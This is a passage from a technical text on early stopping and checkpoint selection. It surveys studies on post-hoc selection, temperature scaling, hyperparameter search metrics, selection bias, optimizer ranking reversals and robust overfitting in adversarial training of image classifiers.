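In the small CIFAR-10 run described earlier, for example, validation loss is lowest at epoch 4 but accuracy is highest at epoch 6, so someone who wants the most accurate network should choose the checkpoint by accuracy. Using accuracy to decide when to stop is riskier. Accuracy dips at epoch 5, so a patience of 1 would end training there and return the checkpoint from epoch 4. Stopping on validation loss with a patience of 3, then keeping the most accurate checkpoint saved, returns the one from epoch 6.

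### Full training and a patience of 20

Apicella and colleagues compared early stopping with post-hoc selection, which means training for the full planned length and then choosing a checkpoint. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 26 tabular data sets for 20,000 epochs each. These networks had 0.3 to 50 times as many weights as training examples. They also trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes.

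The three training losses were cross-entropy, PolyLoss and C-Loss. PolyLoss adds 1 − p to the cross-entropy, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. C-Loss is bounded, so a single confident mistake can add only a limited amount to it.

The goal was to maximize accuracy, macro-F1 or the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) on the test set. Macro-F1 is the average of 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) over all classes, where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. MCC takes every combination of true and predicted class into account.

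For each run, the study measured how much performance the choice of checkpoint cost:

gap = (best test score in the run − test score of the chosen checkpoint) / best test score in the run

Apicella and colleagues compared both methods on the same runs. They trained every network to the end, recorded its scores after each epoch, and then worked out where a patience of 20 would have stopped it. The table gives the 95th percentile of the gap for the tabular data sets with cross-entropy training, so one run in twenty had a larger gap than the value shown.

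| Target metric | Checkpoint chosen by | Full training | Patience of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 | 0.171 | 0.434 |
| Macro-F1 | Cross-entropy | 0.312 | 0.335 |
| MCC | MCC | 0.107 | 0.324 |
| MCC | Cross-entropy | 0.165 | 0.185 |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 0.104 | 0.198 |
| Accuracy | Cross-entropy | 0.125 | 0.171 |

Choosing the checkpoint by the target metric worked better after full training, but choosing by cross-entropy worked better with an early-stopping patience of 20. The gaps are relative to the best macro-F1 in the run, so if the best is 0.80, a gap of 0.171 means the chosen checkpoint scores 0.66, and a gap of 0.434 means it scores 0.45.

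Only the stopping point differs between the last two columns, so the increase from 0.171 to 0.434 must come from runs that ended too soon. They probably ended early because macro-F1 can stay constant while the network is still learning. Suppose 3% of the companies in a data set go bankrupt, and early in training the network predicts that none will. Its macro-F1 then stays at about 0.49 until it predicts its first bankruptcy. Meanwhile, cross-entropy falls as the network assigns a higher probability of bankruptcy to the companies that will go bankrupt. The stopping rule ends the run after 20 epochs without a change in macro-F1, while a rule based on cross-entropy would let it continue.

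A patience of 20 epochs is also very short for these runs, at 0.1% of the maximum length. A data set with 1,000 examples had about 765 left for training after the test and validation examples were set aside, which makes 12 updates per epoch with batches of 64. The rule therefore allowed only 240 updates without improvement. On the largest data set, with 45,211 examples, it allowed about 10,800. The study tested no other patience. A longer one would bring the two columns closer together.

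On the image data sets, cross-entropy was a poor way to choose a checkpoint, with or without early stopping. With cross-entropy training, it gave a 95th-percentile gap in accuracy of 0.183 in both cases. Choosing by accuracy gave a gap of 0.018 after full training and 0.030 with a patience of 20. Stopping early probably made no difference to the 0.183 gap because validation cross-entropy reached its minimum early while accuracy went on improving, as in the 4,000-epoch run by Soudry and colleagues. Choosing by validation C-Loss gave a gap of 0.016 in both cases, perhaps because confident mistakes can't dominate a bounded loss.

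Training with C-Loss was riskier. For image networks trained with C-Loss, with macro-F1 as both the target and the monitored quantity, the gap was 0.037 after full training but 0.972 with early stopping. In the worst runs, early stopping returned a network with almost none of the macro-F1 it would have reached later.

A longer run did not always give a better choice of checkpoint. With cross-entropy training on the tabular data, choosing by validation C-Loss gave an accuracy gap of 0.193 after full training and 0.163 with early stopping. Apicella and colleagues conclude that no criterion is best in all settings. They propose studying rules that use one quantity to stop and another to choose the checkpoint, as in the CIFAR-10 example above, but they did not test any.

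The 95th percentile describes unusually large gaps, and on several data sets most gaps were close to zero. Part of the gap is also unavoidable, because the best of 20,000 test scores is partly due to luck.

### Refine, then calibrate

When a network's probabilities matter as well as its predicted classes, accuracy isn't enough to choose a checkpoint, and the validation loss can rise merely because of growing logits. Berta and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing checkpoints after correcting their confidence:

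1. After each epoch, compute the logits for the validation examples.
2. Find the temperature that gives the lowest validation loss, and record that loss.
3. At the end of training, keep the checkpoint with the lowest recorded loss.
4. Divide the logits of that checkpoint by its temperature whenever it makes predictions.

The recorded loss estimates the refinement error, the part of the loss that correcting the probabilities can't remove. Steps 1 to 3 "refine" the network, and step 4 calibrates it.

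Finding the temperature takes little time because the network doesn't have to process the validation examples again. The loss is a convex function of 1/temperature, so its slope changes sign only once. Berta and colleagues find that point by halving the search interval 30 times. They fit the temperature and measure the loss on the same validation examples. Using separate examples for each step worked no better, probably because it is hard to overfit with one adjustable number.

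They also show when a single temperature is enough to correct calibration. Suppose two classes are equally common, the inputs in each follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, and a linear classifier separates them. Let a measure how well the classifier separates the classes, and let c measure its confidence, as the standard deviation of its logit within a class. The error rate is Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the probabilities are calibrated when c = a. With a = 2.56, the error rate is 10%. If training has pushed c up to 5.12, a temperature of 2 removes all the calibration error and leaves the error rate unchanged. If the classes are unequal in size, the correction must also add a constant to the logit.

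To measure the benefit on real images, Berta and colleagues trained two residual networks ten times on each of three data sets. Each run lasted 300 epochs, with 10% of the training images held out for validation. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. In the table, "raw" means choosing the checkpoint by ordinary validation loss, and "scaled" means choosing it by validation loss after temperature scaling. They applied temperature scaling to the chosen network in both cases, so the differences come only from the choice of checkpoint.

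| Network and data | Test loss, raw | Test loss, scaled | Accuracy, raw | Accuracy, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 | 97.3% | 97.3% |

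The procedure lowers test loss by up to 4%. The confidence intervals for the loss are clearly separate only on CIFAR-100, and those for accuracy only on CIFAR-10. Choosing the checkpoint by Brier score, a bounded loss that needs no temperature, did about as well as the full procedure on CIFAR-10 but worse on CIFAR-100, where it gave a test loss of 1.014 for ResNet-18.

Berta and colleagues also tested the procedure on 196 tabular data sets, with two kinds of neural network and with boosted decision trees. Its advantage became apparent at about 10,000 examples, 1,600 of them for validation. Results on smaller data sets were very noisy. Choosing by accuracy often gave a poor test loss, even after temperature scaling.

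On the larger tabular data sets, ordinary validation loss reached its minimum earliest on average. The loss after temperature scaling reached its minimum later, and accuracy peaked late. Early stopping with a short patience on the ordinary loss could therefore end a run before it reaches the checkpoint with the lowest scaled loss. *Rethinking Early Stopping* ran its experiments to the planned end and chose the checkpoint afterwards, so its results support using the scaled loss to choose a checkpoint but don't show how well it works as a signal to stop training.

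### Rankings that reverse after averaging

Temperature scaling, ensembling and weight averaging can all improve results after training. Weight averaging replaces each weight with its mean over many checkpoints from the same run. Developers usually pick the best checkpoint first and then apply these methods to it, assuming that a better checkpoint will also give a better final result.

In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) found that this assumption often fails when the labels are noisy. They used versions of CIFAR-10 labeled by human annotators, so the mistakes were realistic. For each version, they trained eight ResNet-18 networks for 100 epochs. They then averaged the weights within each run up to a chosen epoch, combined the eight runs into an ensemble and applied temperature scaling. The table compares choosing the epoch by the validation error of the single networks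 with choosing it by the validation error of the final ensemble.

| Wrong labels | Epoch chosen by | Epoch | Test error, single network | Test error, final ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | Single network | 92 | 9.75% | 8.30% |
| None added | Final ensemble | 96 | 9.82% | 8.24% |
| 17% | Single network | 22 | 28.63% | 24.80% |
| 17% | Final ensemble | 67 | 31.58% | 23.50% |
| 40% | Single network | 10 | 46.84% | 44.30% |
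| 40% | Final ensemble | 24 | 49.67% | 42.88% |

(The test labels contain the same kind of mistakes as the training labels, which is why the errors are so high.)

With 17% of the labels wrong, a single network was about 3 percentage points worse at epoch 67 than at epoch 22, but the ensemble built from the longer runs was 1.3 points better. With the original labels, the two ways of choosing a checkpoint gave nearly the same result.

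The largest reversal came from satellite photographs that the network had to sort into 62 types of land use. The labels were mostly correct, but the photograph often didn't contain enough information to identify the type. A single network's loss was lowest at epoch 2, at 1.58, and had risen to 2.83 when training ended at epoch 50. But the ensemble did best when its networks were trained for all 50 epochs, with a loss of 1.31 compared with 1.49 when they stopped at epoch 2. Almost any stopping rule applied to the raw loss would have ended these runs far too early.

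Ranjan and colleagues attribute the reversal to how networks learn from wrong labels. During training, the predicted class changed between consecutive epochs about twice as often for mislabelled training images as for correctly labelled ones. Averaging cancels much of what fluctuates and keeps what is stable. In the period when the reversal occurred, weight averaging lowered the training error on correctly labelled images and raised it on mislabelled ones. The network was still learning useful patterns from the correct labels, but in a single checkpoint the harm from the wrong labels hid this gain.

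The best choice of other settings can reverse too. On the satellite photographs, a constant learning rate gave the worst single networks but the best results after the corrections. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, the most accurate single network was about one sixth of the standard width, while the most accurate ensemble used networks about four fifths of the standard width.

The effect also appeared when Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 8,850 conversations. A single model predicted the wrong next token 32.8% of the time. The final ensemble did so 30.2% of the time when they chose the epoch by the single models' results, and 28.9% when they chose it by the ensemble's results. They report that choosing by the ensemble's results also made the improvement on MMLU, the knowledge test mentioned earlier, more than 1.5 times as large.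 This ratio can be large even when the improvements are small. With weight averaging and temperature scaling but no ensemble, the MMLU score rose only from 46.6% to 47.0%.

An ensemble of eight networks takes eight times as much computation to train and to use, so it isn't a fair comparison with a single network. Weight averaging adds much less computation, since it only requires updating a running mean and produces one ordinary network. On the satellite photographs, weight averaging with temperature scaling gave a loss of 1.55 when its own validation result determined the epoch. When the raw loss determined the epoch, the loss was 1.63, worse than the 1.58 of a single unaveraged network. On five prediction tasks with census data, the choice of epoch made little difference.

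Another option is to average the predictions of checkpoints from a single run. *Forget Me Not* found that averaging only 5% to 10% of the checkpoints gives almost all of the improvement in test accuracy.

Ranjan and colleagues use "post-hoc selection" to mean choosing a checkpoint by its result after such corrections. Apicella and colleagues use the term more broadly, for choosing a checkpoint by any criterion once the run is complete.

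### Dropping settings during a search

A hyperparameter search can save computation by ending the less promising runs early. A common method, successive halving, might start 27 networks and train each for 8 epochs. It then trains the best 9 to a total of 24 epochs, the best 3 of those to 72, and the best one to 216. Hyperband repeats this with different numbers of starting networks and different initial training lengths. A bad stopping decision in these searches discards a whole network that might have turned out best.

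Most searches rank the networks by validation loss. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study on Early Stopping Metrics in HPO*, compared this with ranking by training loss, repeating each search 1,000 times. On Nas-Bench-201, a collection of image networks with different layer types, ranking by training loss led to final networks with test accuracy 0.72 percentage points higher on average, and up to 24.76 points higher in a single search.

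This is surprising, because training loss can't detect overfitting. But in the early rounds the networks have hardly begun to overfit, and the more urgent problem is noise. Guan and colleagues calculate the chance of ranking two networks in the wrong order. If their true average losses differ by Δ, the loss varies between examples with standard deviation σ, and there are n examples, then

chance of a wrong ranking = 1 − Φ(Δ / (σ√(2/n)))

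One of the image data sets in the study has about 3,000 validation examples and 151,000 training examples. With Δ = 0.02 and σ = 1, the chance of a wrong ranking is 22% on the validation set and negligible on the training set. The formula treats the errors of the two networks as independent, but both are scored on the same examples, so the real chance is probably lower. A larger set still ranks the networks more reliably.

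Validation loss also favours small networks in early rounds, because they learn quickly and then stop improving. Guan and colleagues found that the validation loss of larger networks, which eventually did better, fluctuated more at the start, so a search could drop them while their loss was temporarily high.

Training loss's advantage over validation loss disappears as networks train longer. On two tabular data sets from another benchmark, training loss was slightly better with at most 15 epochs of training, but validation loss was better by up to 0.35 points with 30 or 45 epochs. The longer searches also dropped only a quarter of the networks in each round instead of two thirds, so training length may not be the only reason for the change.

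Averaging the loss over three runs with different random seeds made the rankings more reliable on nearly all the tasks, but it tripled the training compute. Averaging over neighbouring epochs helped when validation loss fluctuated a lot but generally hurt when networks learned quickly, because the average then included outdated values.

### How much luck adds to the best score

Even if training changes nothing, the best of many scores is higher than a typical one. Suppose a network has a true accuracy of 90% and the test set has 1,000 examples. The standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. If a run produces 20 checkpoints that are all equally good, their test scores will still differ by chance, and reporting the highest adds on average

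excess = standard error × √(1 − ρ) × m

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two scores, and m is the expected maximum of as many independent standard normal values as there are checkpoints. The value of m is 1.16 for 5 checkpoints, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The table gives the excess in percentage points.

| Checkpoints | 1,000 examples, ρ = 0 | 1,000 examples, ρ = 0.8 | 10,000 examples, ρ = 0 | 10,000 examples, ρ = 0.8 |
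|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, so their results are correlated. The correlation ρ can easily be estimated from how often one checkpoint is right where another is wrong. If two checkpoints each have 90% accuracy and exactly one of them is right on a share d of the examples, then ρ = 1 − d/0.18. A correlation of 0.8 means that exactly one is right on 36 of 1,000 examples. Near the end of a run with a decaying learning rate, the weights hardly change, so ρ is close to 1 and reporting the best checkpoint inflates the score very little. With a high constant learning rate, the predictions fluctuate more and the inflation is larger.

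A separate test set avoids this bias. Suppose someone picks the best of the 20 checkpoints on a validation set of 1,000 examples. If the errors are independent, the chosen checkpoint's accuracy will average 91.8% on the validation set and 90%, its true accuracy, on a separate test set. The 1.8-point drop comes from picking the highest validation score and can be mistaken for overfitting, although the network hasn't become any worse. If some checkpoints really are better than others, choosing on validation data also tends to find a better one, and the test score is still an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

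The same effect inflates the best test score, which Apicella and colleagues use as a reference. Their smallest data sets have about 100 test examples per run. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 4 points, and the best of 100 equally good checkpoints with ρ = 0.8 would score about 4.5 points too high. So even a perfect selection method would fall about 0.05 short of the reference. This doesn't affect the ranking of the criteria much, since all of them are compared with the same reference.

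Searching over settings multiplies the number of candidates, so 50 settings with 20 checkpoints each give 1,000 scores to choose from. If all the candidates were equally good and independent, the best score would be about 3.1 points too high. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studies searches that keep improving the validation score without improving results on new data. Ending the search sooner does not reliably prevent this. With HEBO, a method that uses earlier results to choose which settings to try next, stopping sooner usually changed test performance very little, and made it worse nearly as often as better.

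### Choosing on the test set

Some published research has skipped the separate validation set. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined papers on metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together so that a search can find them. Most of the papers trained on half of the classes and tested on the other half. In these papers, researchers measured test accuracy at regular intervals during training and reported the highest value. They also used test results to tune the settings.

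Other papers reported the accuracy after a fixed number of steps, but Musgrave and colleagues point out that it was unclear how the researchers had chosen that number. If the researchers tried several numbers and kept the one with the best test score, they also used the test set to choose the checkpoint.

In the four years before Musgrave and colleagues' study, papers often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of decade-old methods. When Musgrave and colleagues tuned the settings by cross-validation and kept the rest of the comparison equal, most methods performed about the same. The researchers describe the real progress as marginal at best.

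Choosing the checkpoint on the test set can't explain all of the difference. Some papers also compared a new method on a strong network with older methods on a weaker one. On a set of bird photographs, the share of images whose nearest neighbour showed the same species was 41.1% for one popular network and 51.1% for another, before either was trained in metric learning. This 10-point difference is several times larger than the excesses in the table above. Musgrave and colleagues note, however, that the improvements from one method to the next were often only a few points, and luck in choosing the checkpoint could produce a good part of one.

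They also recommend MAP@R, a less noisy measure than the nearest-neighbour score. The nearest-neighbour score depends on a single neighbour per image, so a small change in the network can change the result for that image. MAP@R considers as many neighbours as there are other images of the same class, and gives more credit when the correct ones come first. Its values had a correlation of 0.81 from one evaluation to the next, compared with 0.73 for the nearest-neighbour score. Less random variation makes it easier to find a good checkpoint, because checkpoints are less likely to score well by chance.

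The practice continued after it was criticized. *Generalized Sum Pooling for Metric Learning* (2023) includes two sets of experiments. One holds out a quarter of the training data at a time for validation. The other follows what the paper calls the "relatively old-fashioned" convention and uses the test set to decide when to stop. Reporting both at least lets readers compare the method with older results and see how it performs under a sound procedure.

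A common reason for skipping validation is that labelled examples are too scarce to spare. Retraining on all the data afterwards, as Prechelt recommends, lets the final model learn from the validation examples too. *Forget Me Not* reports an experiment that used 10% of the training images to choose the settings and then retrained on all of them, with results almost identical to those of the main experiments. Choosing by validation can help even with very little data. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports fine-tuning an image model on a few examples per class. Choosing a checkpoint by a validation score gave higher test accuracy than not selecting one in runs of 20, 50 and 100 epochs, both on images like the training images and on images from other sources.

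## Comparing methods by their learning curves

Researchers usually compare two training methods by taking one number from each run. If validation loss starts rising late in training, that number depends on the point in training at which they take it, and choosing a different point can change which method looks better.

### Two methods over eight epochs

Suppose two methods train the same network on the same data, with these validation losses:

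| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Method B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

With a patience of 2, both runs end at epoch 6 and return the weights from epoch 4. Method A has the lower loss, 0.40 against 0.47 for B. With a patience of 3, A trains for one more epoch and returns the same weights, but B trains past the temporary rise in its loss and reaches 0.38 at epoch 8, 0.02 lower than A. At the last epoch, B's loss is 0.20 lower than A's.

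The comparison with a patience of 2 shows which method does better under that stopping rule, so it tests the rule as much as the methods. A patience of 3 happens to give the same result as choosing the best checkpoint of the full run, so it shows which method can reach the lower loss within eight epochs. The last-epoch comparison matters to someone who will train for exactly eight epochs and keep only the final weights. A's rise in loss after epoch 4 accounts for 0.18 of the 0.20 margin in that comparison, and anyone who saves checkpoints can avoid it.

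The evaluation interval also affects the comparison. If the software computes validation loss only after epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8, a patience of 2 allows four epochs without improvement instead of two. B then trains past its bump and has the lower loss, 0.38 compared with 0.40.

### Where to read the curves

There are five common points at which to compare two runs.

| Comparison point | Question it answers | Main bias |
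|---|---|---|
| Same epoch | Which method is ahead after a fixed number of passes? | Favours fast learners early on, and methods that overfit slowly later |
| Same compute | Which method gives the lower loss for a fixed cost? | Depends on the hardware, the code and the size of the budget |
| Same training loss | Which method generalizes better at an equal fit to the training data? | Leaves out methods that deliberately limit the fit |
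| Each method's own validation minimum | Which method has the better best checkpoint? | Favours long runs, frequent evaluation and noisy curves |
| End of a completed schedule | Which method finishes better at a planned length? | Penalizes a method that needs a shorter or longer run |

In the example, A leads through epoch 6 and B leads at epochs 7 and 8, so comparing them at the same epoch can favor either method. Comparing them at equal compute can change the result again. If an epoch takes twice as long with B, eight epochs of A take as long as four of B, and A leads with 0.40 against B's 0.47.

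Papers on faster training often compare methods by how long each takes to reach a given loss, but the result depends on the target. Method A reaches a loss of 0.47 in three epochs and method B in four, so A is 1.3 times as fast. For a target of 0.42, A still needs three epochs but B needs seven, so A is 2.3 times as fast. Only B reaches 0.39, at epoch 8.

Comparing each method at its own validation minimum is fair if users will also choose among checkpoints. But the lowest of many noisy values is low partly by luck, so the final scores should come from a separate test set.

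Comparing completed schedules avoids judging half-finished runs, but the result can depend on the schedule's length. Eight epochs are too many for A. In a run planned for four epochs, with the learning rate near zero by the end, A might have finished below 0.40. Tuning the length for each method would make the comparison fairer.

### Equal training loss

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested over 40 complexity measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks, and had to choose a point at which to compare the networks. Complexity measures are quantities, such as the size of the weights, that are meant to predict the generalization gap without held-out data. The main set of 2,187 networks covered every combination of three options for each of seven settings, including depth, width, dropout and learning rate.

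Jiang and colleagues stopped each network when its training cross-entropy reached 0.01. With a fixed number of epochs, the networks that trained faster would have fitted the training data more closely. Training loss alone would then have predicted much about generalization, and a complexity measure could have seemed predictive just by tracking how far each network's training had progressed. They warn that the stopping criterion "could completely change the evaluation and the resulting conclusions". They chose training loss over training error because the error is noisier and can't be used to distinguish between networks once it reaches zero.

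Training every model to exactly the same loss was hard. Repeatedly computing the loss on the whole training set would have taken too much computation, so the researchers estimated it from 100 random batches, and the final losses varied slightly around 0.01. Even these small differences had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the generalization gap, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The overall size of the weights had a correlation of only 0.07. One of the best measures, based on how far the weights can move before training error rises, reached 0.48.

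The criterion also limited which networks Jiang and colleagues could study. They left out data augmentation because networks trained with it often couldn't reach a loss of 0.01. They also discarded the networks that never reached the threshold, fewer than 5% of the total. The problem is worse when comparing regularization methods at equal training loss, because the strongest methods may never reach the chosen loss.

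A complexity measure can also keep changing after the network has fitted its training data. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tracked the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along every path through a network. It had been one of the more successful measures in the 2019 study, with a correlation of 0.37. On a set of clothing images, a 50-layer network trained with stochastic gradient descent reached 100% training accuracy at about epoch 27, and its path norm then slowly declined. With Adam at the same learning rate, the network took about 114 epochs, and its path norm was still rising afterwards. Test error was similar in both cases, so the trend in the path norm after 100% training accuracy was a poor guide to generalization. Zhang and Louis suggest that growing logits may explain the drift.

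### Optimizer rankings that flip as the learning rate falls

In language model pretraining, test loss usually doesn't rise during a single pass over the text, but Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that rankings of optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates, can still flip. They compared eleven optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and trained the models on one to eight times the standard amount of text, which is about 20 tokens per parameter.

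While the learning rate was falling, the loss curves of different optimizers could cross several times. Overfitting doesn't explain the crossings, since training and evaluation losses followed roughly the same trend for every optimizer. A more likely reason is that a high learning rate adds a temporary loss, which disappears as the weights settle. Suppose one optimizer has a loss of 3.00 before the learning rate decays, 0.05 of it temporary, and another has a loss of 3.03, 0.12 of it temporary. If the decay removes all the temporary loss, the first ends at 2.95 and the second at 2.91.

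Changing a single setting can have a similar effect. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, changing the weight decay made the loss fall faster at first but level off at a higher value. They recommend comparing optimizers only at the final checkpoint.

Wen and colleagues also tuned the settings of every optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change brought a significant improvement. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Wen and colleagues measured a speedup of at most 1.4 times, which fell to about 1.1 times for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. They attribute many of the larger claims to poorly tuned baselines. In one widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, tuning only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast.

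The remaining speedup of 1.1 is measured in tokens, not computing time. Muon and similar optimizers, which process whole weight matrices instead of single weights, need somewhat more computation per step. Good software can keep the extra computation below 10%, but even that could cancel most of the gain. Benchmark scores didn't improve either. With eight times the standard amount of text, the 1.2-billion-parameter models averaged 67.2% with AdamW and 67.0% with Muon.

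Careful comparisons at the end of training can still disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which also covered eleven optimizers, ranked Mars and AdEMAMix above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found Muon better than Mars. Wen's group thinks the main reason is batch size. The other study did its most thorough tuning with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, compared with at least 400,000 in theirs. Mars and AdEMAMix average out noise in the gradients, which helps more when batches are small. The *OmniOpt* benchmark (2026) measures final quality, running time, memory use and sensitivity to the learning rate separately.

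Developers of large models often need to judge a training run before it ends. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to do this for a model with 8 billion parameters. The developers periodically copied the model and lowered the learning rate only on the copy. The copies finished at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Their benchmark scores rose quickly once the learning rate began to fall, so scores from the main run would have understated what the model could do with the training it had received.

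The end of pretraining may also be the wrong point to compare methods if fine-tuning follows. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that learning-rate decay generally lowered validation loss in pretraining, but that models with moderate decay or none often did as well or better after fine-tuning.

### Robust overfitting

In research on defending image classifiers against attacks, most of the apparent progress over several years came from the choice of checkpoint. An attacker can often make a classifier fail by changing an image so slightly that people don't notice. Adversarial training applies such an attack to each batch of training images and trains the network on the altered versions. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts with a small random change and repeatedly moves each pixel value in the direction that raises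 the loss. After each step, it cuts back any change that exceeds a set limit, typically 8 units on the 0–255 brightness scale. Robust error is the share of images that the network misclassifies under attack.

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated a well-known CIFAR-10 experiment and ran it to the end of training, with the learning rate dropping at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first drop, then rose to 51.4% while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on other data sets too.

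| Data set | Lowest robust test error | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

(The attack on ImageNet had half the usual limit.) Growing logits can't be the whole explanation, because the classification error itself rises.

Many researchers regarded the TRADES method as a substantial advance over basic PGD training. Its published robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, but Rice and colleagues found that this figure came from an early checkpoint with the best test performance. When they trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. They got 42.3% with basic PGD training by choosing its best checkpoint too, using the same network design and attack. Basic PGD training with early stopping could match almost all the recent gains from newer algorithms.

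TRADES at its best checkpoint looks eight points better than the basic method at the end of training, when the basic method's error is 51.4%. If both methods stop early, or both train to the end, they differ by only about a point. Small differences in the attack matter when the gap is this small. Rice and colleagues' own, slightly stronger version of PGD raised the errors at the best checkpoints to 45.0% for TRADES and 43.2% for the basic method.

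Choosing checkpoints by test error could have made both results look too good. To check this, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint for a smaller network. That checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint in the run, so choosing by test error explains little of the effect.

Other remedies did not replace early stopping. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to robust overfitting, and their best checkpoints were worse. At the end of training, penalties on the weights gave robust errors of 53% and 55%, and two kinds of data augmentation gave about 49%. Adding 500,000 extra images, labelled by another classifier, was the only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping, and it did so only when combined with early stopping. The lowest error in that run was 40.2%, but the error averaged 47.1%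 over the last five epochs and fluctuated by about four points. Sampling error on 10,000 test images is only about half a point, so most of the fluctuation came from real differences between checkpoints, which a validation set could help detect.

### Adversarial training since 2020

Robust overfitting almost disappears with enough data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added CIFAR-10 images generated by a diffusion model and trained for 400 epochs, keeping the amount of training per epoch the same. They chose the best epoch by accuracy on attacked validation images. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines four attacks.

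| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy at best epoch | Robust accuracy at last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.5% | 64.5% |

A million generated images improve robust accuracy by 18 points when the last epochs are compared, but by 9 points when the best epochs are compared. Early stopping would also have prevented the loss of accuracy that accounts for the other 9 points.

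The planned training length also affects the comparison. With larger batches, adding 20 million generated images raised the best robust accuracy by 9 points in 400 epochs. Training for 2,400 epochs raised it by another 3.6 points, while doubling the training length without generated images slightly lowered it. A comparison at 400 epochs therefore understates the benefit of the extra data.

Progress in robust accuracy since 2020 goes well beyond choosing a better checkpoint. Wang and colleagues report 53.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a network by Rice and colleagues. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.3% for the most robust of 98 CIFAR-10 networks on a public leaderboard. That network classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, while the best ordinary network classifies 99.5% correctly.

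Without so much extra data, the choice of checkpoint can still decide which method looks better. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA-AT, a method that performs about as well as older methods at the early-stopped checkpoint but clearly better at the last one, because it doesn't suffer from robust overfitting. This makes it useful to people who can't spare data for validation, but people who use early stopping have no reason to expect better results from it.

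Optimizer comparisons can change even more. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against two kinds of attack. One limits the change to each pixel value, and the other limits the total change, so it can alter a few pixels a lot. The table shows the share of images classified correctly under both attacks and a third not used in training.

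| Network | Optimizer | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million weights | SGD | 40.4% | 35.1% |
| 11 million weights | AdamW | 36.5% | 32.4% |
| 11 million weights | Muon | 39.3% | 37.8% |
| 193 million weights | SGD | 36.5% | 33.3% |
| 193 million weights | AdamW | 34.7% | 34.6% |
| 193 million weights | Muon | 39.2% | 11.1% |

On the smaller network, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) leads at the best checkpoint and Muon leads at the final one. On the larger network, the whole ranking reverses between the best and final checkpoints, and Muon falls from first to last. SGD's one-point lead on the smaller network is weak evidence because Yan and colleagues don't report the spread over random seeds. Muon's 28-point drop is much harder to attribute to chance, though it could be peculiar to one run.

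The choice of which accuracy to monitor also matters. Yan and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by accuracy under the attack that limits the change to each pixel. In the large Muon network, this accuracy fell by only 2 points between the best and last checkpoints, while accuracy under the attack that limits the total change fell from 47.7% to 11.1%. Monitoring only the first accuracy would have missed almost all of the decline. Yan and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints by accuracy under all the attacks together.

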